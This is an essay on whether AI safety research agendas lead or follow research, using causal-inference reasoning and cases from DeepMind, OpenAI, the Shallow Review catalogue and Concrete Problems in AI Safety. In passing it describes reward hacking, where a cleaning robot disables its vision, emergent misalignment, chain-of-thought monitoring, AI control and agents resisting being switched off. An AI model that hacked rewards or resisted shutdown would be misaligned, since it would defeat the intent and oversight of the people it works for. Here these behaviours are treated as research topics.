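# Research agendas in AI safety that described ongoing work rather than directing new work

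## What it means for a research agenda to lead or to follow

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from behaving in unintended and harmful ways. People in the field have written many research agendas, which are published documents in which a person, a company or a committee sets out the problems that they, or the field as a whole, are working on or should work on. LessWrong's *Research Agendas*, a reference entry on an online forum that hosts several well-known agendas, applies the term both to areas that people are working on and to areas that they would like others to work on. So a reader who finds a problem on an agenda, and later finds dozens of papers about it, could conclude either that the agenda led researchers to the problem or that it followed work they had already begun.

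### The documents and their readers

Some agendas address a whole field. One is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, which came out of a two-day meeting in May 2026. The meeting had more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. The organisers wanted to drive private and public investment in safety research, and one chapter regroups the priorities by policy area, from cyber misuse to child safety, for the people who set budgets and standards.

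An open-problem list is an agenda made up of separate unsolved questions that any researcher can take up. *Math for AI safety* (2026) is such a list for mathematicians. It advises newcomers to pick a problem whose language already feels familiar, reduce it to the simplest interesting case and start proving things. It then lists mentoring programmes, institutes and grantmakers, so that readers who like a problem know where to look for supervision and funding.

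A laboratory plan, such as Google DeepMind's, sets out how an AI company's own staff intend to make its systems safe. Such plans also feed into wider agendas. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, drew on material from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as from the UK's AI Security Institute and several groups of researchers. A problem that one company's staff were already working on could therefore end up on a list of priorities for the whole field.

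A catalogue of research records what researchers are doing without recommending it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, funded by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, is a large recent example. Its compilers went through a year of alignment papers and forum posts, spent about two hours on each entry and arranged some 800 links under headings, partly to help newcomers get their bearings and find out whom to ask. They call one section a set of "things people happen to be doing, rather than a normative taxonomy". A similar catalogue from 2023 included any work that its compiler, who signs as Gavin, had heard of and that at least one person had recently been doing. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses citation data instead of word of mouth. CSET's analysts grouped papers by their citation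 links, then searched the groups for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

A describing agenda is one whose items researchers were mostly working on before it came out. A directing agenda is one that caused work that would otherwise not have happened, or would have happened later or with fewer people. Neither classification depends on what the document is called or what its authors intended. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for instance, presents 18 priority areas and invites new entrants, which is plainly an attempt to direct. The attempt succeeds only if someone who would otherwise have done something else takes up one of those areas.

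### Influence as a counterfactual

Claims of influence often rest on a single verb. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes interpretability and other lines of work as having "emerged" from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 agenda. The word "emerged" leaves open whether the agenda produced that work or only came before it. Settling this requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what researchers would have done if nobody had published the agenda.

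Statisticians have a notation for questions of this form. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain it for a treatment that a person either receives or does not. Each person has one potential outcome with the treatment and another without it, and the effect of the treatment is the difference. Put an agenda in the place of the treatment and a research topic in the place of the patient, and the agenda's influence is

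$$I_k(t) = Y_k(1,t) - Y_k(0,t)$$

Here *k* is a topic on the agenda, *t* is the date at which the counting stops, and *I<sub>k</sub>*(*t*) is the agenda's influence on the topic. *Y<sub>k</sub>*(1,*t*) is the amount of research on that topic between the agenda's publication and date *t*, and *Y<sub>k</sub>*(0,*t*) is the amount there would have been over the same period if the agenda had not appeared. Both can be measured in papers, researchers or money, as long as they use the same unit. The date matters because some of an agenda's influence is to make work start sooner. If an agenda prompts people to start in 2017 on something they would otherwise have started in 2020, the difference may be large at the end of 2019 and much smaller, as a share of the total, ten years later.

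Only *Y<sub>k</sub>*(1,*t*), the outcome with the agenda, ever happens, so the outcome without it can't be observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a problem of missing data. A medical trial gets around it by averaging over many patients, some treated and some not. The effect on one particular patient generally can't be known without strong assumptions. A famous agenda is much like a single patient, because there is only one document, one field and one history.

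The zero in the formula, which stands for "no agenda", also needs a precise definition. Wang and colleagues give obesity as the classic example of a badly defined treatment, and "no agenda" can be just as vague. It could mean that its writers published nothing, published six months later, or gave the same advice in conference talks. The most useful reading is that the document does not appear, but everything else up to its publication date stays the same, including its writers, their grants and the available AI models. Other people could still write their own agendas. On this reading, an agenda had little influence if a nearly identical one would have come out a month later, however many people read it.

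Health researchers have been formally ranking their research questions for longer, and their record shows how easily the work that follows an agenda can be mistaken for the agenda's effect. Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, reviews a procedure in which experts propose questions and then score them, which has been used in more than 200 published exercises. He insists that its impact be judged against what would have happened without it, but the evaluation he reports did not make that comparison. A World Health Organization team took the 20 top-ranked newborn-health questions from 2014, searched for later studies, trials and grants up to May 2022, and rated uptake as high for 8 questions, moderate for 11 and low for 1.

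The figure of nineteen out of twenty is hard to interpret because Rudan describes no comparison with questions that missed the list. *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths*, which used the same scoring procedure, acknowledges that the best-scoring questions may favour what researchers know best and reflect research already in progress.

*Iran's research prioritization*, a more worrying case, compares 5,049 registered clinical trials with the health ministry's list of national priorities. Among trials on communicable diseases, 56.4% matched the list, compared with 32.8% of those on non-communicable diseases. But adherence was not significantly higher during the list's five years than in the five years before. The list may still have had an effect, since adherence might have fallen without it. Even so, a large share of a field's work can match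 a list without the rise in adherence one would expect from a successful list.

### Three explanations for one sequence

When a research agenda comes out and matching papers follow, the agenda may have caused the work. If it did, somebody read it, or heard of it from a supervisor or a funder, and changed their plans.

Another possibility is that the agenda described work already under way. In that case, researchers listed projects that they or their colleagues had begun, and the papers came out later because research takes months or years to publish.

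An agenda and the papers that match it may also have a common cause. A new kind of AI model, a public failure or a new source of money can draw attention to a problem, and the people writing the agenda and the papers respond to it separately. Casper and colleagues revised the Singapore priorities partly because autonomous AI agents had become more capable and incidents of misuse more frequent. Researchers who had never heard of the Singapore meeting could see the same changes.

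Software engineering is an example of how strong this kind of pull might be. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2026) classified 4,790 papers from three leading conferences. By 2025, AI appeared in more than half of the papers, and 92.6% of the AI papers from 2023 onwards used language models to revisit problems the field already recognised. These trends alone do not identify their cause. Still, a list published in 2022 that urged researchers to try language models on software testing and repair would now seem to have predicted the field's direction, even if no one in the field had read it.

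An invented case shows how little the bare sequence reveals. A researcher publishes a list in January, with an item on detecting when a chatbot conceals what it knows. One paper on the subject appeared in the year before. Twenty appear in the two years after. Here are three histories that fit:

- A professor reads the list and gives the problem to four students, and a foundation copies the item into its next call for proposals. Without the list there would have been 3 papers. Its influence is 20 − 3 = 17.
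- The researcher spent the previous autumn visiting six groups that had experiments on concealment running, and wrote down what they told her. They had published almost nothing yet. Without the list there would still have been 20 papers, and its influence is 0.
- In December a company released a chatbot that concealed things in front of millions of users. The researcher added the item that week. The groups that went on to write the papers started in February, for the same reason, and never opened the list. Its influence is again 0.

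In all three cases, a chart of papers per year would show the same jump from one paper to twenty. The six groups had not yet published, so a lack of earlier papers does not rule out earlier work. Even proof that the work began after the list would not show that the list caused it, because the December chatbot could have caused it instead.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a job-training course. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and they are also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Similarly, a topic that is already growing is more likely to be included in a research agenda, and more likely to keep growing whether or not it is included.

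### Matters of degree

Real cases will rarely be this clear-cut. If 12 of the 20 papers would have appeared anyway, the list accounts for the other 8, or 40%, and neither "led" nor "followed" is a fair summary.

An agenda item can both describe and direct work, or do neither. It does both if it describes a busy line of work and then causes that work to double in size. It does neither if it names a problem that nobody is working on and the problem stays as neglected as before. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (Traag, 2019) found a comparable mixture in scientific publishing. Papers in high-impact journals collect more citations, either because the journals pick papers that would have done well anywhere or because publication there adds citations. A comparison of citations to preprints with citations to the published versions showed that both were true. Similarly, the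 people who write an agenda may select topics that were already going to grow, and the agenda may then make them grow faster.

An agenda can lead and follow to different degrees on different items. It may contain one problem that its authors had been studying for two years, another taken from a neighbouring field with hundreds of active researchers, and a third that nobody had worked on. A single verdict on the agenda averages over these differences and can be wrong about every item, so it is safer to judge each one separately.

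Researchers can also describe their work in an agenda's terms without changing what they do, which increases the number of papers that match the agenda. According to Gavin's 2023 catalogue, the field has no common knowledge of what has been renamed.

### Who needs the answer

Funders have the most money at stake in whether agendas lead or follow. If past agendas mostly directed research, then a meeting of a hundred experts and some months of drafting may be a cheap way to change what a field works on. If they mostly described it, a funder who wants new work should pay for it directly, through grants and fellowships on the neglected items, and use the agenda as a record of current work. Such a record is useful because, as Gavin observes, nobody can optimise an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. It would be an expensive mistake to read it as a list of gaps and pay another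 group for work that several are already doing.

A funder's question is also somewhat easier to answer than a historian's. A funder deciding whether to pay for the next agenda can make do with a rough idea of what agendas tend to do, but a historian who credits *Concrete Problems* with a particular research programme has to judge what would have happened without the paper. Wang and colleagues distinguish asking what an action would do from asking what would have happened in a case that has already run its course. The second question typically requires stronger assumptions, which often cannot be tested.

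New researchers also use research agendas to choose a first project. If an item describes existing work, they can look for mentors, code and baselines, but they will also have competitors with a year's head start, so it makes sense to contact the people doing that work first. An item nobody is working on has fewer competitors but offers less help. People may have overlooked it, or several may have tried it and given up without saying so, and a newcomer should find out which before spending a year on it.

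If agendas have a poor record of directing research, people writing the next one would need to arrange money or supervisors for the items they most want done, not just list them. They could also make their influence easier to judge by recording who is already working on each item before they publish. *Setting Global Research Priorities in Pediatric and Adolescent HIV* (Irvine, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar exercise. The researchers matched their top-ranked questions against ongoing and planned studies before settling on their final themes, and found 113 such studies for children and 106 for adolescents. The paper suggests repeating the exercise after five to ten years and comparing the results. It also reports that another group counted the publications that followed its own priority list but could not clearly attribute them to the list.

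## How laboratory plans and field catalogues come to describe existing work

Few agendas record who was already working on each item, so readers have to reconstruct how the items got there. A safety team can turn its own projects into a plan, outsiders can sort a year of other people's papers under headings, or dozens of researchers can pool the problems they think matter. All three methods tend to produce lists made up largely of existing work, though rarely entirely. The documents of Google DeepMind's safety team are the best example.

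### A team turns its projects into a plan

The team works on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at a wide range of tasks. In a 2023 strategy talk to trainees in the field, one of its researchers divided alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, into components of a safe system and "enablers" that make the components easier to get right. The researcher then sorted the team's current projects under those labels. The team's biggest bets were scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone), mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a neural network performs) and tests for dangerous capabilities.

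The team's next summary of its recent work, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), focused mainly on the same bets. It was meant to help other researchers build on that work and see how their own fitted in. The summary dates from August 2024, though one copy has October in its title. The team now called scalable oversight "amplified oversight", and a subteam called Frontier Safety was now responsible for the capability tests.

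The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), followed in April 2025. It explains in more than 100 pages how the company means to prevent severe harm from AGI, and its thirty authors call it a research agenda. They include all three people who wrote the 2024 summary, so to a large extent the people running the projects chose the plan's contents.

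Two of their stated reasons for choosing an area favour existing work. They give priority to areas that already have empirical support, which an untouched problem can't have. They also find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want protections the company could put in place quickly, and they concentrate on techniques that fit how it already trains models. Longer-term research, such as the theoretical study of agents, falls outside the main approach. A third reason can favour new work, since they also prioritise areas that seem necessary for reducing risk, and a necessary area may have nobody working in it.

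The table lists the plan's main components beside the project headings from before and after the plan. The last column comes from *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

| Component of the 2025 plan | August 2024 summary | July 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Heading (Frontier Safety) | Heading |
| Amplified oversight | Heading | Heading |
| Interpretability | Heading | Heading |
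| Monitoring | Future investment | Heading |
| Robust training | Future investment | No heading |
| Uncertainty | Future investment | No heading |
| Security against the model itself | No heading | Partly under monitoring |
| Guiding model behaviour | No heading | No heading, some overlap with a new area |
| Safer design patterns | No heading | No heading |
| No main component | Causal alignment | Causal alignment |

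Capability testing, amplified oversight and interpretability were clearly under way before the plan. But the plan has eight components aimed at misalignment, the risk that an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Only two of them had a heading the year before.

In the closing section of the 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues explain where several of the others came from, which counts against reading the plan as only a record of existing work. They wrote that their existing bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk", so they were mapping the ways misalignment could arise and using the map to reorder their priorities. They argued that even perfect oversight during training might not be enough, because a system can behave differently in situations it never met in training. They therefore expected to need uncertainty estimation, monitoring and adversarial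 training, which exposes a model to inputs that make it misbehave.

The plan eight months later includes all of this. In it, Shah and colleagues say they put significantly more emphasis than Anthropic, a rival AI company, on robust training, monitoring and security. The team had no project heading for any of these in 2024. A team that was only writing up its current projects would probably not have given them this emphasis.

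Still, a missing heading is weak evidence that nobody was working on a topic. Robust training mostly targets goal misgeneralisation, where a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and the team had a project on that in 2023. The plan's robust training therefore looks new compared with the 2024 headings, but like old work compared with the 2023 talk.

The status of grokking research changes across these documents. Grokking is when a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly starts to do well on new ones. In 2023, predicting such changes was one of the enablers. By August 2024 the team had published an explanation of grokking that correctly predicted several new phenomena, but the safety benefit had mostly not appeared, and the team had decided not to invest further in the "science of deep learning". The 2025 plan lists the science of deep learning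 among the longer-term bets outside the main approach. That placement probably reflects how one project turned out as well as a judgement about what the field needs, but someone who read only the plan would see just the judgement.

Causal alignment, which studies how an AI system's incentives shape its behaviour, is less closely connected to the plan. It was a project in 2023 and a heading in 2024 and 2026, but it is not one of the plan's main components. The researcher who led it in 2023 co-wrote the plan. The plan is therefore an incomplete record of the team's work, and work on causal alignment continued despite its low profile there.

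### What writing the plan changed

The intention to reprioritise is evidence that planning directed the work, but it dates from before publication. If the company had never released the plan, its researchers would still have had their map of the risks, and most of them would presumably have gone on to the same projects. Planning may therefore have redirected the team a good deal, and publication hardly at all. Publication could have had more effect on outsiders, who had no drafts to read.

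In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, a podcast interview from just after the plan came out, Filan asked what the point of the document was, given that most of it would be familiar to people in the field. Albanie, who wrote much of the section on assumptions, did not dispute this. He said a plan with no signs of novelty might be a great sign of the field's maturity, and that the aim was to lay out the approach and invite criticism from inside and outside the company.

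Albanie's account of the writing mostly fits the view that the plan described existing work. He said that writing it made him examine assumptions that were "implicit in how we were approaching research", such as the assumption that AI abilities improve fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort grow. He found working through the arguments for this different from stating it loosely in conversation and deriving research from it. The team was therefore already relying on these assumptions before it justified them in the plan. Filan also asked why the team kept up interpretability work that had not yet produced safety-critical applications. Albanie thought the possible payoff justified the risk, but he added that team members' different tastes in research also inform its direction, in "a kind of combination of bottom-up and top-down". The plan may therefore partly describe the staff's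 preferences.

He could not say when planning for the document began, only that he wrote his section in late 2024 and that the team is always replanning to some degree. The plan therefore has a publication date but no clear starting date, which makes it harder to compare the team's work before and after April 2025.

The interview also contains the best evidence that writing the plan changed somebody's research. Albanie looked closely at scenarios in which AI greatly speeds up AI research, came to think they were more important, and moved more of his effort towards them. He had begun learning about the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and thinking about tools to help people allocate resources when events move quickly. This is one author's recollection, and he would have felt the effect even if the company had never released the plan.

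Fifteen months after publication, Shah and Farquhar reported that the plan and a later roadmap on AI control had been very useful for organising the team's work. (AI control means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned.) The projects fit that claim only in part. Monitoring grew into a main area, but the team had prioritised experimental work on it "a couple of years ago" because it seemed plausible that companies would soon need it. Both the decision and the reason therefore came before the plan. Robust training and uncertainty, which were also on the 2024 list of needs, still had no heading in 2026. Headings are a crude measure, though, because the team's amplified oversight heading includes a technique that limits how far ahead a model plans for reward, which could as easily count as a safer design pattern.

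Some of the biggest changes in the team's work after 2024 seem to have come more from failed experiments and a changed view of the technology than from its plan. Its interpretability researchers moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into more readable parts, after mostly negative results on practical tasks. The team also started an area called Deep Alignment, which works with the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, on the behaviour of current models. The team used to avoid such work because it considered it a poor analogy for future risks. Shah and Farquhar say this changed because models now look similar enough to the systems that could substantially accelerate AI research.

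### A claim to have moved the field

Shah and Farquhar also claim influence well beyond their own team. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Shah and Farquhar say that a couple of years earlier, the prevailing opinion was that this text is effectively useless because it often misrepresents how a model reached its answer. They argued that the text can mislead on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it, but has to contain the relevant information on hard tasks, which the model can't solve without it. The team co-wrote a position paper with several other organisations that presented this argument in its first figure, and then tested the argument in experiments. Their impression is that the work "meaningfully moved the field" towards seeing the chain of thought as worth preserving, and led to a tentative industry consensus.

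Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a different history in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that OpenAI understood the potential of chain-of-thought monitoring while it was developing reasoning models. When it released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to protect the text from pressure to make it look acceptable. If he is right, one of the largest companies in the supposed consensus did not need DeepMind to persuade it. Both accounts come from people describing their own employer's foresight. Both could be true if OpenAI was convinced early and DeepMind's papers persuaded others.

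The claim is testable because the necessity argument is distinctive enough to trace. Someone could collect papers and company safety documents from 2024 onwards, record whether each one treats the chain of thought as useful, and see whether opinion shifted before or after DeepMind's papers. The claim fails if opinion shifted before them. If it shifted afterwards, the next step is to check the reasons authors give. Those persuaded by DeepMind should give the necessity argument or cite the work behind it. If authors mostly cite OpenAI's monitoring results, or their own experience once reasoning models became common, DeepMind deserves less of the credit.

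### Outsiders sort the field's papers

The compilers of a catalogue have less of their own work to promote, but they still have to choose what to include. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* describes its selection process on a companion page, *Methodology*. Its compilers gathered preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, posts from two online forums, and links that other people had collected. They drafted headings from the previous year's list, their own expertise and the first papers to come in. Once they had about 300 links and the number was growing fast, they built software that used language models to discard irrelevant links and provisionally assign the rest to headings. Then they divided about 70 headings among themselves, went through the remaining links by hand, and split or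 merged headings where the papers didn't fit. They included about 700 of more than 2,000 links.

The headings therefore came before most of the sorting. The compilers tried having an AI system rebuild the headings from the papers, but the results weren't very good. This matters to anyone who uses the catalogue to date a line of work. A heading can survive because it was on last year's list, and a new one can appear because the compilers changed how they divide the field.

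The compilers also use the word "agenda" for a cluster of papers with similar methods, similar aims or some social connection between the researchers, whether or not a document sets it out. The biggest is "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by training on their outputs, which they roughly estimate occupies more than 500 people. They call it "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". The compilers were labelling work that already existed, but a historian who later found it in a list of agendas, with hundreds of people attached, could easily conclude that a written agenda had directed the work.

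The section that the compilers describe as things people "happen to be doing" covers what they call model psychology. One entry is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. The compilers say this new agenda quickly led to a stream of work, and they list 17 outputs. The work seems to have started with a surprising experimental result, which other researchers then wanted to explain.

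Search terms easily find papers that describe themselves as AI safety, but they miss papers on the same question that use different words, so the compilers need another way to find those written by people outside the 120. They added "steerability" to the search terms because some academics prefer it to "alignment". Relabelling work can therefore make a heading in the catalogue look busier.

The compilers admit that they mostly capture work that people can already write papers about, although they try to include early-stage ideas. In July 2026, for example, Shah and Farquhar of DeepMind wrote that most of their amplified-oversight effort went into experiments on debate, where AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and that this work was still unpublished. A catalogue of public papers would therefore understate the amount of work on debate.

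The catalogue's totals don't measure the field's growth either. The review had about 200 links in 2023, about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the other 440 presumably came from a more thorough search.

Some entries were also wrong. A reader from AE Studio reported in the comments that three outputs in the company's entry had correct links but titles that matched no real paper or post. A critique listed in the same entry did not seem to exist, and its link looked like a language model's placeholder. The reader could not tell how many other entries had the same fault. The compilers say they gave language models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, so these errors apparently got past their checks. Wrong titles don't change a count of papers, but anyone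 using the catalogue to establish who did what, and when, would need to open the links.

### OpenAI's output without a public agenda

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists OpenAI's "public alignment agenda" as "None", with a pointer to one researcher's personal views, and counts 13 OpenAI outputs for the year. It counts 14 for Google DeepMind and lists the 2025 plan as that company's agenda. For Anthropic, it counts 21 outputs and lists several agenda documents.

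OpenAI and DeepMind have nearly equal totals in the catalogue, although OpenAI had no current public agenda. A large company can evidently produce a steady flow of safety research without one, so a match between DeepMind's plan and its papers doesn't show that the plan led to the papers. DeepMind's total also includes the plan itself, and the catalogue's year began four months before the plan came out.

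The comparison can't show how much difference an agenda makes, because the totals are not adjusted for team size and depend on what each company chooses to publish separately. According to the entry, OpenAI puts much of its public safety work into the long system cards that accompany its models. OpenAI also had an earlier plan, *Our approach to alignment research*, which proposed pushing existing alignment ideas as far as possible and building AI systems that could help with alignment research. Some of the 2025 work may stem from that plan.

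A company without a public agenda may still have a private one. OpenAI's job advert for a *Research Program Manager, Alignment* describes a team whose priorities change with the evidence, the risks and the company's needs, and a manager who will write its project plans. It is unclear how firmly such priorities bind anyone. The catalogue quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they are going to work on. The comparison therefore offers, at most, evidence about the effect of publishing an agenda, and little about the effect of having one.

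OpenAI has since published more about its alignment research, though the additions are closer to a record of work than to a plan. A member of its alignment team wrote in *Announcing*, a post about the company's new alignment research blog, that OpenAI had done more safety research than expected and that much of it had no suitable place to be published. *Hello World*, the blog's first post, describes the blog as a lab notebook for work that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. A blog like this will raise the number of papers and posts in any later catalogue even if the amount of research stays the same.

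Other documents contain pieces of an agenda. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside researchers whose priority areas, including robustness, safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents, are broad enough to cover much of the field. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, another job advert, describes the team's recent research on training models to confess their mistakes, then says this work "reflects a broader agenda" of making models follow human intent. Though only one sentence in an advert, this shows how easily an organisation can present a finished project as part of an agenda. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concerns the layers of protection around its models and is closer to risk management. The company has also described its safety strategy as five layers, from value alignment to system safety.

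Pachocki's essay may be the closest thing to a successor. To organise research, he separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI system tries to do what it has been asked, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to good principles in unfamiliar situations. He reviews the two main kinds of training in use and their weaknesses, and calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether the training works. He also wants to combine it with monitoring of a network's internal activity, and says OpenAI is already pursuing this. If the essay counts as an agenda, it mostly describes work already under way. Whether the catalogue's "None" still holds depends on how detailed a document must be to count as an agenda.

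### Many contributors, one list

Catalogues and priority lists are harder to separate than their names suggest. The Shallow Review's *Methodology* lists the 2025 Singapore Consensus among efforts to map the field, alongside literature surveys and a funder's call for proposals. The Consensus drew on laboratories' own material, so their projects could enter it through those documents as well as through the people at the meeting.

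A group choosing problems for an agenda probably favours existing work, even if nobody is trying to promote their own. Each problem needs someone to raise it and enough others to agree that it belongs. A researcher who has spent two years on a problem can state it precisely and point to early results, which nobody can do for a problem that has no researchers. The finished agenda may then present every problem as a shared priority, with little sign of who proposed it.

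Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, written by the company's own alignment team, has the same difficulty more obviously. A laboratory's staff know most about the problems they have tried, and recommending those problems to others also brings in collaborators and useful results. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* seems to count the document twice, as part of Anthropic's agenda and as one of the company's 21 outputs for the year. Anyone comparing agendas with outputs would have to count it in only one of them.

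*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also from 2025, offers a small piece of evidence in the other direction. The Shallow Review recommends it for its strong framing of the field, but says that such framings are not useful for descriptive purposes. That suggests the paper is organized by what researchers need to solve rather than by what they are doing. The individual problems could still have come from existing work, since a group can take twenty current projects and sort them under the questions they are meant to answer.

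An obvious check is to see how many items on a list match something its contributors had already published. With a long list of contributors, the result means very little. Suppose that each of *n* contributors has previously worked on a share *p* of all the topics that could have gone on the list, and that they chose the items without any regard to their own work. The chance that a given item still matches at least one contributor's earlier research is

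$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 5%, the chance of a match is 5% with one contributor, 79% with thirty, the number of authors on DeepMind's plan, and 99% with a meeting of a hundred. Real contributors' interests overlap, which lowers these figures, but a consensus list could still match its contributors' past work almost perfectly without any of them having pushed for a project.

A better check would look at individual contributors. If those who drafted items were more likely than other qualified contributors to have already been working on those topics, that would suggest self-selection. This check requires knowing who drafted each item, which a long alphabetical author list doesn't show.

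## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, item by item

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was written by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Amodei and Olah. It reviews the earlier work on each problem and cites 170 works in all. The small number of authors and the reviews of earlier work make it easier to see where the agenda's items came from. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of AI systems. It concentrates on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

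"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong goal. If it earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase on the way, which is a negative side effect. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may disable its vision, which is reward hacking. The third problem, scalable oversight, concerns goals that are right but impractical to check often. The last two can cause harm even when the goal is right. A robot that is still learning might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, so it needs a way to explore safely. It might also use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked in a factory. This is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions a system learned in and those it meets in use.

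### A review that was also an agenda

Amodei and colleagues wanted to highlight problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced AI systems, and to review the existing literature. Dario Amodei explained both aims in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He had found a fair amount of earlier work, but it was scattered across fields that had little contact with one another, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He wanted to collect it in one place and add an agenda for future work.

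Requiring problems to be ready for experiments favours work close to what people are already doing. An experiment needs a system to test, a task for it and a way to score the result, and researchers are most likely to have all three where somebody has been working for a while. Amodei seems to have generally preferred such problems. According to jefftk's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he thought that the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems, and that people can do it the same way as any other machine learning research.

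A neglected problem can meet the requirement if somebody has built suitable tools for another purpose. Hardly anyone had studied side effects as a general problem, but a toy world containing a block and some vases is easy to program. Amodei and colleagues also suggested reusing the simulated rooms with keys and lava flows from a 2015 paper on how agents can motivate themselves without outside rewards. The requirement therefore makes an agenda depend more on existing tools than on existing research on the problem.

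### What each item drew on

Amodei and colleagues found "a sizable body of prior work" on two of their five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, and called safe exploration arguably the most studied problem in the document. They found less prior work on the other three, though the gap was smaller for scalable oversight than for reward hacking and side effects. They therefore treated those three sections as exploratory and their proposed solutions as preliminary.

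| Item | Earlier work they cite | Experiment they propose | Their own earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An informal post on low-impact agents; measures of an agent's influence | Move a block past randomly placed vases with no instruction to avoid them | None cited |
| Reward hacking | Mostly theory; feedback loops in advertising systems | More realistic versions of a test in which agents can distort their own perception | None cited |
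| Scalable oversight | Learning from sparse or indirect feedback | Learn simple control tasks with reward on 10% of attempts, then Atari games | An informal essay; a training method that resembles reward prediction |
| Safe exploration | Two thorough reviews; methods that limit risk or keep actions reversible | A suite of toy worlds with many kinds of pitfall | A method for verifying that noisy systems stay within safe limits |
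| Distributional shift | Statistics, econometrics and anomaly detection | A speech recogniser that can tell when it is unsure | Speech recognition; estimating errors without labelled data |

The last column is based on what the six authors acknowledge in the text and on their reference list. At least nine of the 170 references are to work by one or more of them, and none of those nine is cited in the sections on side effects or reward hacking. So their research overlaps most with the items that already had the most prior work.

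Distributional shift is the item that most clearly describes work already under way. Some of the authors had seen speech recognisers make confident mistakes on noisy recordings, and one had found that training on several kinds of data helped. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei, the lead author, said that a recogniser trained on clean, unaccented American speech performs terribly on accented or noisy speech. The proposed experiment continued work from his previous job. Its goal is a recogniser that is well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

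Even this item has a part that looks like new work, so labeling the whole item "describing" would be inaccurate. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent in unfamiliar conditions could gather information by moving closer to a sound or trying a risky action on a small scale first. As far as they knew, this was mostly unexplored in reinforcement learning.

Both launch announcements acknowledged that much of the agenda was not new. Google's, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), said that machine learning researchers had already thought "quite a bit about most of these problems". Paul Christiano, another of the paper's six co-authors, wrote OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) with Greg Brockman. They said that many of the problems were not new and that some were already "being integrated into OpenAI Gym", the company's collection of practice tasks for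 reinforcement learning. They also said they hoped to inspire more people to work on safety.

The Gym remark shows how work can precede an agenda by a very short time. The safety tasks in Gym covered scalable oversight and interruptibility (whether people can switch an agent off without it learning to resist), and both used a simulated pole balanced on a cart. Amodei and colleagues proposed the same pole-balancing task as a first experiment on scalable oversight. The Gym work was already under way on publication day, so publication can't have caused it, but writing the paper could have, because OpenAI staff were involved in both the paper and Gym. The remark covers only part of the paper's list, since Gym had no tasks for side effects or safe exploration.

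### Side effects after 2016

Earlier work on side effects was limited. Amodei and colleagues cited a 2012 Stuart Armstrong post on reduced impact whose title ends with "help needed". They suggested several approaches of their own, including an impact regulariser, which penalises an agent for changing its environment. They also saw that the simplest version would fail, because an agent that loses reward whenever the world differs from its starting state has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything.

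Victoria Krakovna, who later became the first author of DeepMind's main paper on side effects, called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a milestone in setting concrete research objectives in her post of 22 June 2016, *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (Krakovna, 2016). So at least one future side-effects researcher thought of the paper as an agenda. However, she was already familiar with the work, as Amodei and colleagues thank her, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg for detailed feedback. All three later co-wrote DeepMind's papers on side effects.

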